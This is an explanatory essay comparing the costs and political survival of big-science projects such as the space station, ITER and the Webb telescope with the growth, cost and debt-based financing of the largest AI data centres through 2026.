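One difference between the space station and the SSC was where the money went. In the 1992 debate, David Obey, who wanted to end the station, called it "a flying pork machine" because NASA had placed contracts in a majority of congressional districts (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Steven Weinberg, a Nobel laureate who had campaigned for the SSC, made a similar point in a 2012 talk, calling a large laboratory "a public works project" that local politicians support and most others oppose or ignore (The Space Review, *Big science in an era of tight budgets*). He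 remembered a congressman from upstate New York who had tried to bring the SSC to his region, then fiercely opposed it when Texas won. According to Scientific American's *Science Is the 99 Percent*, Weinberg suggested that more expensive projects may even do better because more people can have a share.

The White House also fought harder for the station. Five days after the one-vote margin, the House backed it again by 220 to 196, and NASA's administrator credited White House lobbying. In June 1994 the House backed it by 278 to 155. AIP attributes the wider margin to the redesign, lower costs and a new agreement to cooperate with Russia. The end of the Cold War, which had weakened the SSC's claim to national prestige, gave the station a new diplomatic purpose.

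The money already spent probably also helped the station, though it is hard to say how much. NASA had spent about a third of the station's expected cost by 1992, while the SSC had used about a fifth of its expected cost when Congress cancelled it. Neither project had yet produced much that scientists could use.

Congress kept funding the space station even after GAO's *International Space Station* estimated in 1998 that developing, assembling and operating it would cost the US about $96 billion. In October 2026 NASA asked companies to propose commercial replacements.

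### ITER's treaty

ITER came closest to collapse before construction, when France and Japan competed to host it. Weinberg thought the contest had nearly ended the project, according to Physics Today's *Steven Weinberg in the New York Review of Books* (2012). The members chose France, and their treaty took effect in October 2007.

Under the treaty, members mostly contribute components instead of cash, as the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) explains. Each government can therefore spend much of its share on its own industry. Leaving is also difficult because the other members would have to replace the missing parts. Russia still takes part despite EU sanctions, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the EU's continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology.

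Contributions in kind make the total cost hard to establish. Europe's share alone has risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026). If Europe pays 45% of construction, that suggests a total above €50 billion. This is only a rough guide because earlier European estimates also covered related activities, and other members may make their parts for less.

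The treaty has protected ITER from cancellation better than from delay. Under the 2016 schedule, the machine would burn its intended fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, in 2035. ITER (2024) moved this to 2039. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports that the expected end of the whole project moved from 2042 to 2059, and that the auditors doubt the EU's nuclear research budget can sustain the higher payments. Assembly has recently gone better. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that workers had installed seven of the nine modules that form the reactor's core by late November 2026.

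ITER could also lead to commercial fusion power, which governments want more than knowledge of plasma, while a Higgs factory would lead to no comparable product. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission published a strategy for making fusion commercial. It aims to have rules and finance ready by 2034 for companies to build power plants.

### Webb, a telescope with no purpose beyond science

The James Webb Space Telescope is harder to reconcile with the view that big machines survive only when they serve an aim other than science. American astronomers ranked it their top large space mission in 2001, when they expected it to cost $1 billion and launch in 2007, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *The Next Great Observatory* (2011). By 2011 the development cost had reached about $8 billion.

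That July a House subcommittee proposed ending the project, complaining that Webb was "billions of dollars over budget and plagued by poor management" (Physics Today, *Congress proposes canceling space telescope*, 2011). The full committee refused to restore the money. Barbara Mikulski, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, replied that cancellation would "kill 2,000 jobs nationwide". Congress eventually provided $530 million for the next year.

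The danger to Webb may have been smaller than it looked. Lamar Smith, a Republican congressman, later told astronomers that the subcommittee's chairman had wanted to draw the White House's attention to the telescope's problems. Webb was also cheaper than the SSC, with a 2011 cost of $8 billion that was roughly half the auditors' $11 billion forecast for the collider after adjusting for inflation.

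NASA took half of the additional money from its astrophysics, solar and planetary programmes, and half from an account that supports the whole agency. Weinberg complained that the rest of NASA's astrophysics was "being starved". CERN had also cut other research to rescue the LHC.

### A telescope that shrank to fit its budget

The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs telescopes in Chile for a group of mostly European countries, reduced its plans for a giant telescope before construction. In the late 1990s it began studying a telescope with a 100-metre mirror, which it expected to cost more than €1 billion. In 2005 reviewers found the idea feasible but recommended something smaller and less risky. ESO moved to a 42-metre design, then reduced it to 39 metres in 2011, mainly to save money. The 39-metre design is now the Extremely Large Telescope.

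A 39-metre telescope mirror collects only about 15% as much light as a 100-metre one. The smaller telescope still costs more than €1 billion, roughly the same as the early estimate for the larger one. That estimate was probably too low.

Telescopes are easier to scale down than colliders, because a smaller mirror still reveals new objects, though fewer and less clearly, while a collider with too little energy may produce nothing new.

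### Does each advance have to cost more?

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher made the general case for rising costs in a 1978 book and restated it in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (Rescher, 1996). He compares science to exploration. Researchers start with conditions close to everyday life, then move towards more extreme ones, such as higher energies, lower temperatures and fainter signals. They eventually make the main discoveries possible at each level of technology. Further progress requires the next level, which usually improves some capacity about tenfold and costs more than the last.

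If each level costs $k$ times as much as the one before, and the first costs $c$, then

$$\text{cost of level } n = c\,k^{\,n-1}.$$

With a constant budget, the wait for each level is $k$ times as long as the previous one. Progress never stops, but it grows only as the logarithm of total spending. In *Priceless Knowledge?*, Rescher therefore argues that science is limited by what people can afford, not by any theoretical barrier.

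Colliders fit this pattern reasonably well. Between CERN's Proton Synchrotron and the LHC, collision energy rose about 1,900-fold while the cost of a machine rose about tenfold. Each tenfold step in energy roughly doubled the price, so $k$ was about 2. Under Shiltsev's square-root formula, the next tenfold step would multiply the price by about 3.2. This difference matters because $k$ depends on how often engineers find a better method, and nothing in Rescher's argument implies that it will stay constant. The argument also can't be used to predict the price at which funders will stop.

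Weinberg's essay *The Crisis of Big Science* (2012) focuses more on the funders. According to the blog post *Steven Weinberg* (2012), it begins with Ernest Rutherford's discovery of the atomic nucleus a century earlier, when his team consisted of one postdoctoral researcher and one undergraduate, with a grant of £70. Later discoveries needed higher energies, and the apparatus grew until it was visible in the landscape. Weinberg expected the next accelerator after the LHC to be "a very hard sell" and feared that the search for the laws of nature could halt for a generation.

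His forecast for accelerators has been right so far, since no government has committed the money for a successor to the LHC. His account of the SSC is less convincing. He blamed most of its cost increase on Congress for spending too little each year, but in the official estimates, slower funding accounts for only about $2.2 billion of the rise from $5.3 billion to $11 billion.

Weinberg thought the United States could afford more public spending, including on science, and called the opposite claim a fallacy. He blamed hostility to taxes for the cost ceiling, which he saw as a political choice that voters could change.

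### When new methods make old frontiers cheap

The best reply to Rescher is that an invention can make a measurement cheap enough for a small laboratory. Rescher himself gives the example of the emanation electroscope, which measures how quickly a radioactive gas decays. It was a research instrument around 1900. Graduate students were using it by the mid-1930s and college students by 1949, and a cheap model later reached high schools. But by then researchers had moved on to other equipment. Rescher argues that science rarely benefits when an old discovery becomes cheaper to make, because it has already been made.

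The outlook is better in some fields, where costs have fallen. The international project that sequenced the first human genome cost almost $3 billion, and a laboratory can now sequence one for a few hundred dollars. The lower cost let researchers compare the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people, which was itself new science. In *What should science cost?*, Lang counts automated sequencing among the tools that have opened up new ideas and argues that the price of equipment influences what scientists choose to study.

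Genome research could benefit so quickly because many cheap measurements add up to a large result, but many low-energy collisions do not add up to a high-energy one. A plasma accelerator 30 cm long can now give electrons more energy than the Bevatron's 1954 record, but the LHC's protons still have almost 700 times as much energy as those electrons. Colliding beams made a new range of energies cheap to reach, so another such invention is possible, and physicists have been looking for one for decades.

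### The price at approval

Governments approved each of the three machines at a much lower price than it eventually reached. By the time they knew the real cost, they also had to consider contracts, partners and money already spent. These cases are therefore better evidence of the cost governments will tolerate than of the cost they would knowingly approve. Because all three projects survived, they also cannot show how often such commitments fail to save a project.

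Even so, no single cost limit explains the outcomes. The space station was first estimated at $8 billion, or roughly $25 billion today, which is more than the $19 billion CERN wants for FCC-ee, and its later costs were far higher. But it had a president's support, contractors across the country and a role in foreign policy. ITER has a treaty and the hope of a new source of energy. Webb had less backing of this kind, but it also cost much less.

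Annual spending shows a somewhat clearer pattern. Congress gave Webb $530 million in 2012, and the EU's budget for ITER in 2021–27 averages about €0.8 billion a year. Clinton's $640 million request for the SSC was in the same range before adjusting for inflation. Only the space station has regularly received several billion dollars a year from one government, and scientific research was never its main appeal. For a machine built only for research, support seems to become difficult at around $1 billion a year from a single funder, though this is a rough estimate based on few cases. FCC-ee would need about that much from all of CERN's members together.

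## The size and cost of the largest AI training clusters

Companies now build AI data centres that cost more than any collider, and often finish them in two or three years. Training the models behind chatbots takes an enormous number of simple calculations, so developers spread the work over many thousands of specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these facilities, ranked Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest at the end of November 2026. A site of that size costs about $47 billion at current prices.

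### Runs, clusters and sites

Published prices can refer to a training run, a cluster or a whole site. A cluster is a group of linked chips, and a training run is one use of a cluster to produce a model. A site, or AI data centre, consists of one or more clusters and their buildings, cooling and electrical equipment.

The sums are very different, as the older Colossus 1 site in Memphis shows. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, opened it in 2024. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated that the site's cluster of 200,000 Nvidia chips and the equipment around them had cost $7 billion by March 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), the whole site, including its buildings and some newer chips, had cost $12.9 billion by June 2026.

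A training run costs much less than the cluster because it uses the cluster for only part of its life. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a large AI data centre costs about $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of computing equipment. The estimate spreads the purchase price over the equipment's lifetime and adds financing, electricity, maintenance and other running costs. Colossus 1 had about 278 MW of computing equipment in early 2025, so it would have cost roughly $2.4 billion a year. A three-month run using every chip would have cost about $600 million.

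Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the computing performance that the largest known training runs required. A three-month run on a tenth of Colossus 1 would have cost about $60 million, not including researchers' salaries or the experiments that precede the final run.

Electricity is a small part of the annual cost. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and usage, electricity for a site with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total of $8.5 billion. The lifetime of the chips affects the total much more. If they last three years, the total rises to about $13 billion a year, and if they last seven, it falls to $7 billion.

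A large site may not contain one large training cluster. Amazon's Project Rainier supplies computing to Anthropic, which develops Claude. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that the project spans three states and that most of its chips run finished models for users. The figures below for whole sites therefore measure how much computing equipment companies can put in one place, not how much they use for a single training run.

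### What a gigawatt costs

The usual measure of a site's size is its IT power, the electrical capacity of its computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of this, and land, buildings and electrical works for the other $12 billion. The estimate for a site is then simply

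$$\text{Capital cost} \approx \$38\ \text{billion} \times \text{IT power in GW}.$$

This formula is linear, so doubling a site's power doubles its price. Under Shiltsev's formula for colliders, doubling the energy, tunnel length and power together raises the cost by only about 40%. A single price per gigawatt works reasonably well because the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. Newer chips do more calculations for the same electricity, but they also cost more.

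The price per gigawatt is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) puts it at $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an article on Investing.com, reports estimates of about $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought Nvidia's estimate was probably based on more expensive future chips.

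Few companies publish how much power their sites can use, so Epoch AI often estimates it from satellite images. Computing equipment turns almost all its electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units outside a building indicate how much power the building can use. At a Google data centre in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Other cases are less clear, and Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

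Companies' own announcements can give much lower figures than outside estimates. Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* describes the company's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant as fulfilling an initial $3.3 billion pledge. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) estimates that the first building alone cost $14.0 billion, including its chips. At $12 billion per gigawatt, constructing that 369 MW building would have cost about $4.4 billion, so the pledge probably left out most of the computing hardware.

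SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI reportedly will spend $18B+ more on Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that xAI planned to spend at least $18 billion on 300,000 chips for Colossus 2, or $60,000 each, not counting servers and related equipment.

### How fast clusters have grown

The table combines growth rates from two sources. Pilz and colleagues cover clusters that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened, and Epoch AI covers the largest single site at each date.

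| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance of leading clusters | 2019–25 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Number of chips | 2019–25 | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| Performance per chip | 2019–25 | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| Hardware cost | 2019–25 | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Power | 2019–25 | 2.0-fold | 12 months |
| Record compute at one site | Since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
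| Record power at one site | Since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |

Up to 2025, performance grew about 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the performance per chip each rose about 1.6-fold a year, so they contributed about equally. Spending rose 1.9-fold a year, which means performance per dollar rose about 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in performance.

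By the same calculation, higher spending accounts for only about 30% of the rise in collision energy between CERN's Proton Synchrotron and the LHC. The growth of AI clusters has depended much more on higher spending, although over a far shorter period.

In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that cost about $200 million and had almost 28,000 AI chips. Colossus 1, the leader in March 2025, had about seven times as many chips and 57 times the performance, and cost 35 times as much. Companies drove much of the increase. The performance of their leading clusters grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for government and university clusters.

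To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts their compute into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same peak performance. The record for a single site rose from 80,000 in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch fitted its trend to these records. Extending it to the end of November gives about 1.45 million, almost exactly the estimate for Colossus 2 at that time.

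Compute has grown 3.3-fold a year and power only 2.3-fold, because newer chips deliver more compute per watt, a gain of about 1.4-fold a year. Since the price per watt is roughly constant, the cost of the largest site has probably risen about as fast as its power, doubling every ten months. That would be somewhat faster than hardware costs grew before 2025.

All these rates have wide margins of error. Pilz and colleagues had data on only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity. The trend in power rests on six records, and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana set two of them by expanding beyond its own earlier record. When Epoch AI varied the dates and sizes of sites within plausible limits, the growth in record compute ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

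### The largest sites in late 2026

The power and compute figures below are Epoch AI's estimates from the end of November. The costs are based on a price of $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | Cost (billion dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 | 47 |
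| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 | 39 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | 31 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 | 26 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 | 24 |

New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by compute because it uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about a third less compute per megawatt than the newer Nvidia chips in Colossus 2. In early November New Carlisle still had the most power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while Colossus 2 already had more compute. Colossus 2 then expanded from 946 to 1,246 MW, which put it first on both measures.

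Electrical power is a more useful measure than compute for the cost ceiling because it follows price more closely. New Carlisle cost about $8 billion more than Abilene but has a fifth less compute. Compute matters more in determining which models a developer can train.

Colossus 2, the largest site, has about 8% of the combined power of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, and these sites contain less than half of the world's AI compute. Particle physicists, by contrast, have only one collider at the highest energies.

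### Planned sites

These are the largest sites under construction by planned power, with completion dates from Epoch AI. The costs again assume $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Site | IT power when complete (MW) | Expected completion | Cost when complete (billion dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 2,263 | 2028 | 86 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,925 | 2028 | 73 |
| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle) | 1,750 | 2028 | 67 |
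| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 1,632 | 2028 | 62 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,531 | 2027 | 58 |

Most of Fairwater Wisconsin has not been built yet. Epoch AI expects a second building to double the site's power to 737 MW in February 2027. The remaining two-thirds of the planned power would come from nine more buildings. Workers were still levelling the ground for them in May 2026, and the expected completion date of May 2028 is based on an assumed construction time of two years.

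The plans for Fairwater Wisconsin have already changed. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the site would use 3.3 GW, including cooling, by late 2027. The current plan comes to about 2.7 GW, also including cooling, with completion some months later. Epoch also expected the site to cost more than $100 billion, compared with $86 billion now. A lower price per gigawatt explains much of that reduction.

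Meta has described a larger version of Hyperion. gentic.news reports a $27 billion investment in a site that would start at 2 GW and eventually reach 5 GW. If the 5 GW includes cooling, the site would cost about $150 billion by Epoch's rule of thumb of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. Meta has given no clear completion date, so the 5 GW figure is much less certain than the 1,632 MW in the table.

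Some announcements give the total power capacity for all of a company's projects, not the size of a single site. For example, Musk told investors that SpaceX had a tentative target of 20 GW but would probably have about 15 GW by the end of 2027, according to Bavto (2026).

### AI data centres and colliders in 2026 dollars

Shiltsev's collider estimates are in 2014 dollars, and US consumer prices have since risen by about 40%. In 2026 dollars, his range for the LHC is roughly $10–15 billion. By his formula, the Superconducting Super Collider would have cost about $29 billion, and a 100 TeV ring on a new site would cost about $42 billion. Colossus 2 has already cost more than any of these, and Fairwater Wisconsin would cost about twice as much as the 100 TeV ring.

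Shiltsev's figures follow the broader US accounting, while Epoch's include only land, construction and equipment. CERN's narrower estimate of $19 billion for FCC-ee may therefore be the fairest comparison, and New Carlisle cost about twice that.

AI companies also spend money much faster than accelerator builders do. Construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 (DataCenterNews, *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth*, 2025), and by October 2026 the site had cost $39.3 billion (Epoch AI, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, 2026), an average of about $19 billion a year. Spending on large accelerators has typically peaked at $0.2–0.5 billion a year.

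Under Epoch AI's assumptions, an AI data centre with 1 GW of IT power uses about 7 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than twice the limit of 3 terawatt-hours that Shiltsev assumed for a future collider.

A cost ceiling of $10–30 billion is therefore specific to colliders and the governments that fund them. AI data centres have a different limit because companies fund them and expect them to earn money.

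### The projection for 2030

Pilz and colleagues projected that, if the trends of 2019–25 continued, the leading cluster in June 2030 would have two million chips, draw 9 GW and contain $200 billion of computing hardware. They estimated that the buildings and other facilities would add about $90 billion. Epoch's current prices give almost the same total, about $285 billion for a 9 GW site, assuming that cooling and other overheads add 20% to 7.5 GW of IT power.

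The table compares this projection with the largest actual or planned site at each date. The power figures include cooling, which I estimate using Epoch AI's standard allowances. The costs cover hardware only.

| Date | Projected power | Projected hardware cost | Largest site | Its power | Its hardware cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2026 | 0.6 GW | $14 billion | Colossus 2 | 1.3 GW | $25 billion |
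| June 2027 | 1 GW | $25 billion | Colossus 2 (planned) | 2.1 GW | $40 billion |
| June 2028 | 2 GW | $50 billion | Fairwater Wisconsin (planned) | 2.7 GW | $59 billion |
| June 2029 | 5 GW | $100 billion | No firm plan | – | – |
| June 2030 | 9 GW | $200 billion | No firm plan | – | – |

In mid-2026 the largest site, Colossus 2, was about a year ahead of the projection. However, the projection is for a single cluster, and three companies use Colossus 2, so its largest cluster may be much smaller than the site. Under current plans, the largest site would stay ahead until 2028, but by a shrinking margin.

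Epoch AI finds a similar slowdown in planned sites. The three record-setting sites it expects in 2028 would each have about half the power they would have if the trend since mid-2024 continued. Under current plans, the power record would grow about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold under that trend. Epoch considers this weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, because there are few data points and companies may still expand or speed up their projects.

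To reach 9 GW by June 2030, the power of the largest site would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year after Fairwater Wisconsin opens. At 1.5-fold a year, the largest site would reach only about 6 GW by then, with roughly $140 billion of hardware, and would pass 9 GW about a year later. Companies have completed sites of more than 1 GW in two years or less, so the lack of firm plans for 2030 does not rule out the faster rate.

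Pilz and colleagues expected power to be a tighter constraint than money or chips. A 9 GW site would need the output of about nine nuclear reactors, along with permits, transmission lines and equipment that are already hard to obtain. They thought companies might respond by spreading training runs across several sites. The largest single site could then stop growing even while the compute for each model kept rising.

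## Who pays for AI clusters and where the money could run out

In 2018 and 2022, researchers tried to estimate when AI training would become too expensive to keep growing. They based their spending limits on research budgets and the costs of earlier projects such as Apollo and the search for the Higgs boson. The cost of a single training run has stayed well below most of those limits, but total spending on data centres has passed nearly all of them.

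### Two forecasts based on earlier projects

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, or roughly tenfold a year. Chips were getting cheaper much more slowly, so Carey estimated that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The largest so far, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million. If $t_{10}$ is the time that costs take to rise tenfold, then

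$$\text{years left} = t_{10} \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{cost ceiling}}{\text{current cost}}\right).$$

Carey assumed that a company would spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. For the US government the limit was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, which Carey gave as the Manhattan Project's share. The trend would reach the private limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government's in 5 to 6. Much cheaper specialised chips might add another 3 to 4 years, so the trend had to end within 10 years at most. (A slip in the working makes $t_{10}$ about 7–9% too long, which hardly affects the conclusion.)

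Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended a nearly identical trend using the cloud prices of the time. The table shows when, by their calculation, one training run would cost as much as each item listed.

| Comparison | Cost | Date on the trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
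| One year of Apollo, at 2.2% of GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| The whole US economy | US GDP | June 2026 |

Even if the price of compute halved every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already.

The trend had probably broken already. According to figures in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, used only about a quarter of the compute that the trend predicted for the end of 2021. By the same figures, the largest known model in mid-2025, seven years after Carey's forecast, had used about 2,500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every 3.5 months over those seven years would have multiplied compute by 17 million.

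Both forecasts were therefore right that the trend could not last, but cost ceilings do not seem to have ended it. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of annual costs, a three-month run using every chip at Colossus 2, the largest site, would cost about $2.6 billion. That is a fifth of the Higgs figure and about an eighth of Carey's limit for a company.

The Colossus 2 site alone cost about $47 billion, more than twice Carey's private limit, and Amazon plans to spend more in 2026 than Carey thought the US government could put into one experiment. Carey's limit came from research budgets, but a data centre can also serve paying customers for years, so companies can justify spending far more on it. Companies have kept adding compute, though too slowly to keep up with the old trend, whereas Lohn and Musser expected progress to rely less on adding it.

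Growth this fast also makes the choice of ceiling almost irrelevant. The 2.2% that Lohn and Musser use for Apollo is about four times the share implied by Carey's figures for NASA, which spent $4.5 billion in 1966, when GDP was $815 billion. The 2.2% may be Apollo's share of the federal budget instead. Correcting for this would make the Apollo date only seven months earlier. Almost any ceiling is a few years away, so the calculation can show that growth must slow but gives little idea of when or why.

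### From operating cash to outside money

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for data centres with cash from their existing businesses, such as advertising, software and online shopping. The table shows how quickly their capital expenditure has grown. The first three rows come from *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) and cover Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The last two are projections by the credit rating agency S&P that also include SpaceX.

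| Period | Capital expenditure |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | $97 billion |
| 2025 | Over $400 billion |
| 2026 | Over $800 billion (projected) |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion (projected) |
| 2025–30 in total | Over $7 trillion (projected, AI and data centres only) |

S&P's figures imply that growth will slow sharply after 2027. The first three years account for about $2.5 trillion of the $7 trillion, which leaves an average of roughly $1.5 trillion a year for 2028 to 2030, only slightly more than in 2027. S&P expects the total to exceed $7 trillion, so growth could be somewhat faster.

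Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that in 2026 the five companies' capital expenditure will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, dates a similar crossover to the third quarter of 2025, but it compares investment with operating earnings, which are usually lower than operating cash flow because depreciation is deducted from them.

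Amazon's capital expenditure now exceeds the cash its operations bring in. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $139.5 billion in 2025 and free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, of $11.2 billion. In the 12 months to September 2026, operating cash flow rose to $168.3 billion, but free cash flow fell to minus $42.4 billion. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) attributed the fall mainly to purchases of property and equipment, which were $94.8 billion higher than in the previous 12 months.

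Alphabet and Meta also spent more than they took in during the third quarter:

| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | –$42.4 billion over 12 months |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | –$9.1 billion in the quarter |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | –$2.1 billion in the quarter |

Amazon still plans capital expenditure of $220 billion for 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, including robots and satellites as well as data centres (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Meta plans to spend $135–145 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*).

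The gap is likely to widen. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the five companies' capital expenditure was growing by 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). If both total about $800 billion in 2026, at those rates spending would reach $1.36 trillion in 2027 and cash flow $0.98 trillion. The companies would need almost $400 billion from other sources, before paying any dividends.

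The five have turned first to bonds, issuing $121 billion in 2025, up from $40 billion in 2020 (Fortune, 2026). By mid-2026, AI-related borrowing made up roughly 30% of net new dollar bonds from highly rated companies (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026). The five also sell shares, which adds no debt but reduces existing owners' stakes. Alphabet raised $84.75 billion this way in June, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter it sold another $12.4 billion of stock and borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

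The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published research on this shift at ten large US technology companies in November 2026, summarised in EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). From late 2024 to mid-2026, data centre builders invested an average of $196 billion a quarter, nearly equal to their operating cash flow of $198 billion. The investment figure is well above the capital expenditure that builders report, so it probably includes research and development. Their net borrowing rose to $30 billion a quarter, from $3 billion in a period before ChatGPT. Payments to shareholders fell from 27% of operating cash flow to 14%.

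These companies are still not heavily indebted by ordinary standards. Debt across the ten fell from nearly 30% of assets in 2023 to about 25% in early 2026 because their assets grew faster than their debt, while other listed US companies stayed near 34%. But the ten include chipmakers, which have been repaying loans, and the figures leave out future lease payments and promises to buy equipment.

### Leases, chip-backed loans and guarantees

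A technology company can use a data centre without owning it. A developer or investment fund sets up a separate company, which borrows most of the construction cost and rents the finished site to the technology company for many years. Lenders accept this because a tenant with a high credit rating has promised to pay the rent. Van Nieuwerburgh uses Meta's Hyperion site as an example.

This brings in money from pension funds, insurers and private lenders, who might never invest in an AI company directly. But the separate company may carry a lot of debt even if the tenant has little, and its lenders depend on one or two customers. If the tenant leaves, the lenders could end up with a specialised building full of outdated chips.

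Commitments of this kind are already larger than the debt in the companies' accounts. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found $1.65 trillion in lease and purchase commitments at US technology giants, compared with $1.35 trillion of recorded debt. These commitments had grown eightfold in four years. Alphabet alone listed $1.08 trillion of future commitments in its October filing, some extending beyond 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Like a borrower, a company that has committed to buying chips still has to pay if demand for AI is lower than it expected.

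Companies have also begun to borrow against their chips. Amazon has announced a financing facility of up to $80 billion secured on the hardware it buys, according to *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026), a Chinese report on technology companies that act like banks. Chips are riskier collateral than buildings because their resale value can fall quickly when newer ones come out.

Guarantees help to solve that problem. Nvidia has promised lenders on several data centre projects that it will cover the shortfall if the assets lose too much value. Alphabet guarantees some of the rent that Fluidstack, a small cloud company, owes for sites run by TeraWulf. For a planned 8 GW site in Ohio, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank would pay for construction, OpenAI would rent the site, and Nvidia would supply chips and guarantee a lease worth about $100 billion.

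Nvidia has good reasons to offer such support. Chipmakers take in almost twice as much cash as they invest, according to the St. Louis Fed's figures, and the guarantees help Nvidia's customers keep buying. But if demand for AI fell, Nvidia would lose sales just as lenders called on its guarantees.

Nobody knows the total size of these obligations. S&P's head of digital infrastructure, Mark Habib, said in October that some may not appear in company disclosures, and that the agency had no estimate of how much debt they might add (*S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*, EconoTimes, 2026). Hyperscalers are the biggest cloud companies.

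### Is capital running short?

In December 2025, Bank of America thought the largest companies had more than enough room to borrow (Ma, 2025, *AI hyperscalers have room for 'elevated debt issuance'*). Less than a year later, *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) collected signs that money was getting harder to raise. OpenAI had cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing about $11 billion. A lending executive at a large European bank said the bank was close to its lending limit for the sector. The heads of Broadcom and Nvidia, which both sell AI chips, also described capital as scarce or a possible constraint.

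Meta had enough money for its current needs when it announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, but a committee of its board thought it prudent to act "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". In the same few weeks, SpaceX borrowed $40 billion, Microsoft $25 billion, and Oracle said it would raise $20 billion. If other companies reason as Meta did, fear of a shortage will itself lead more of them to raise money at once.

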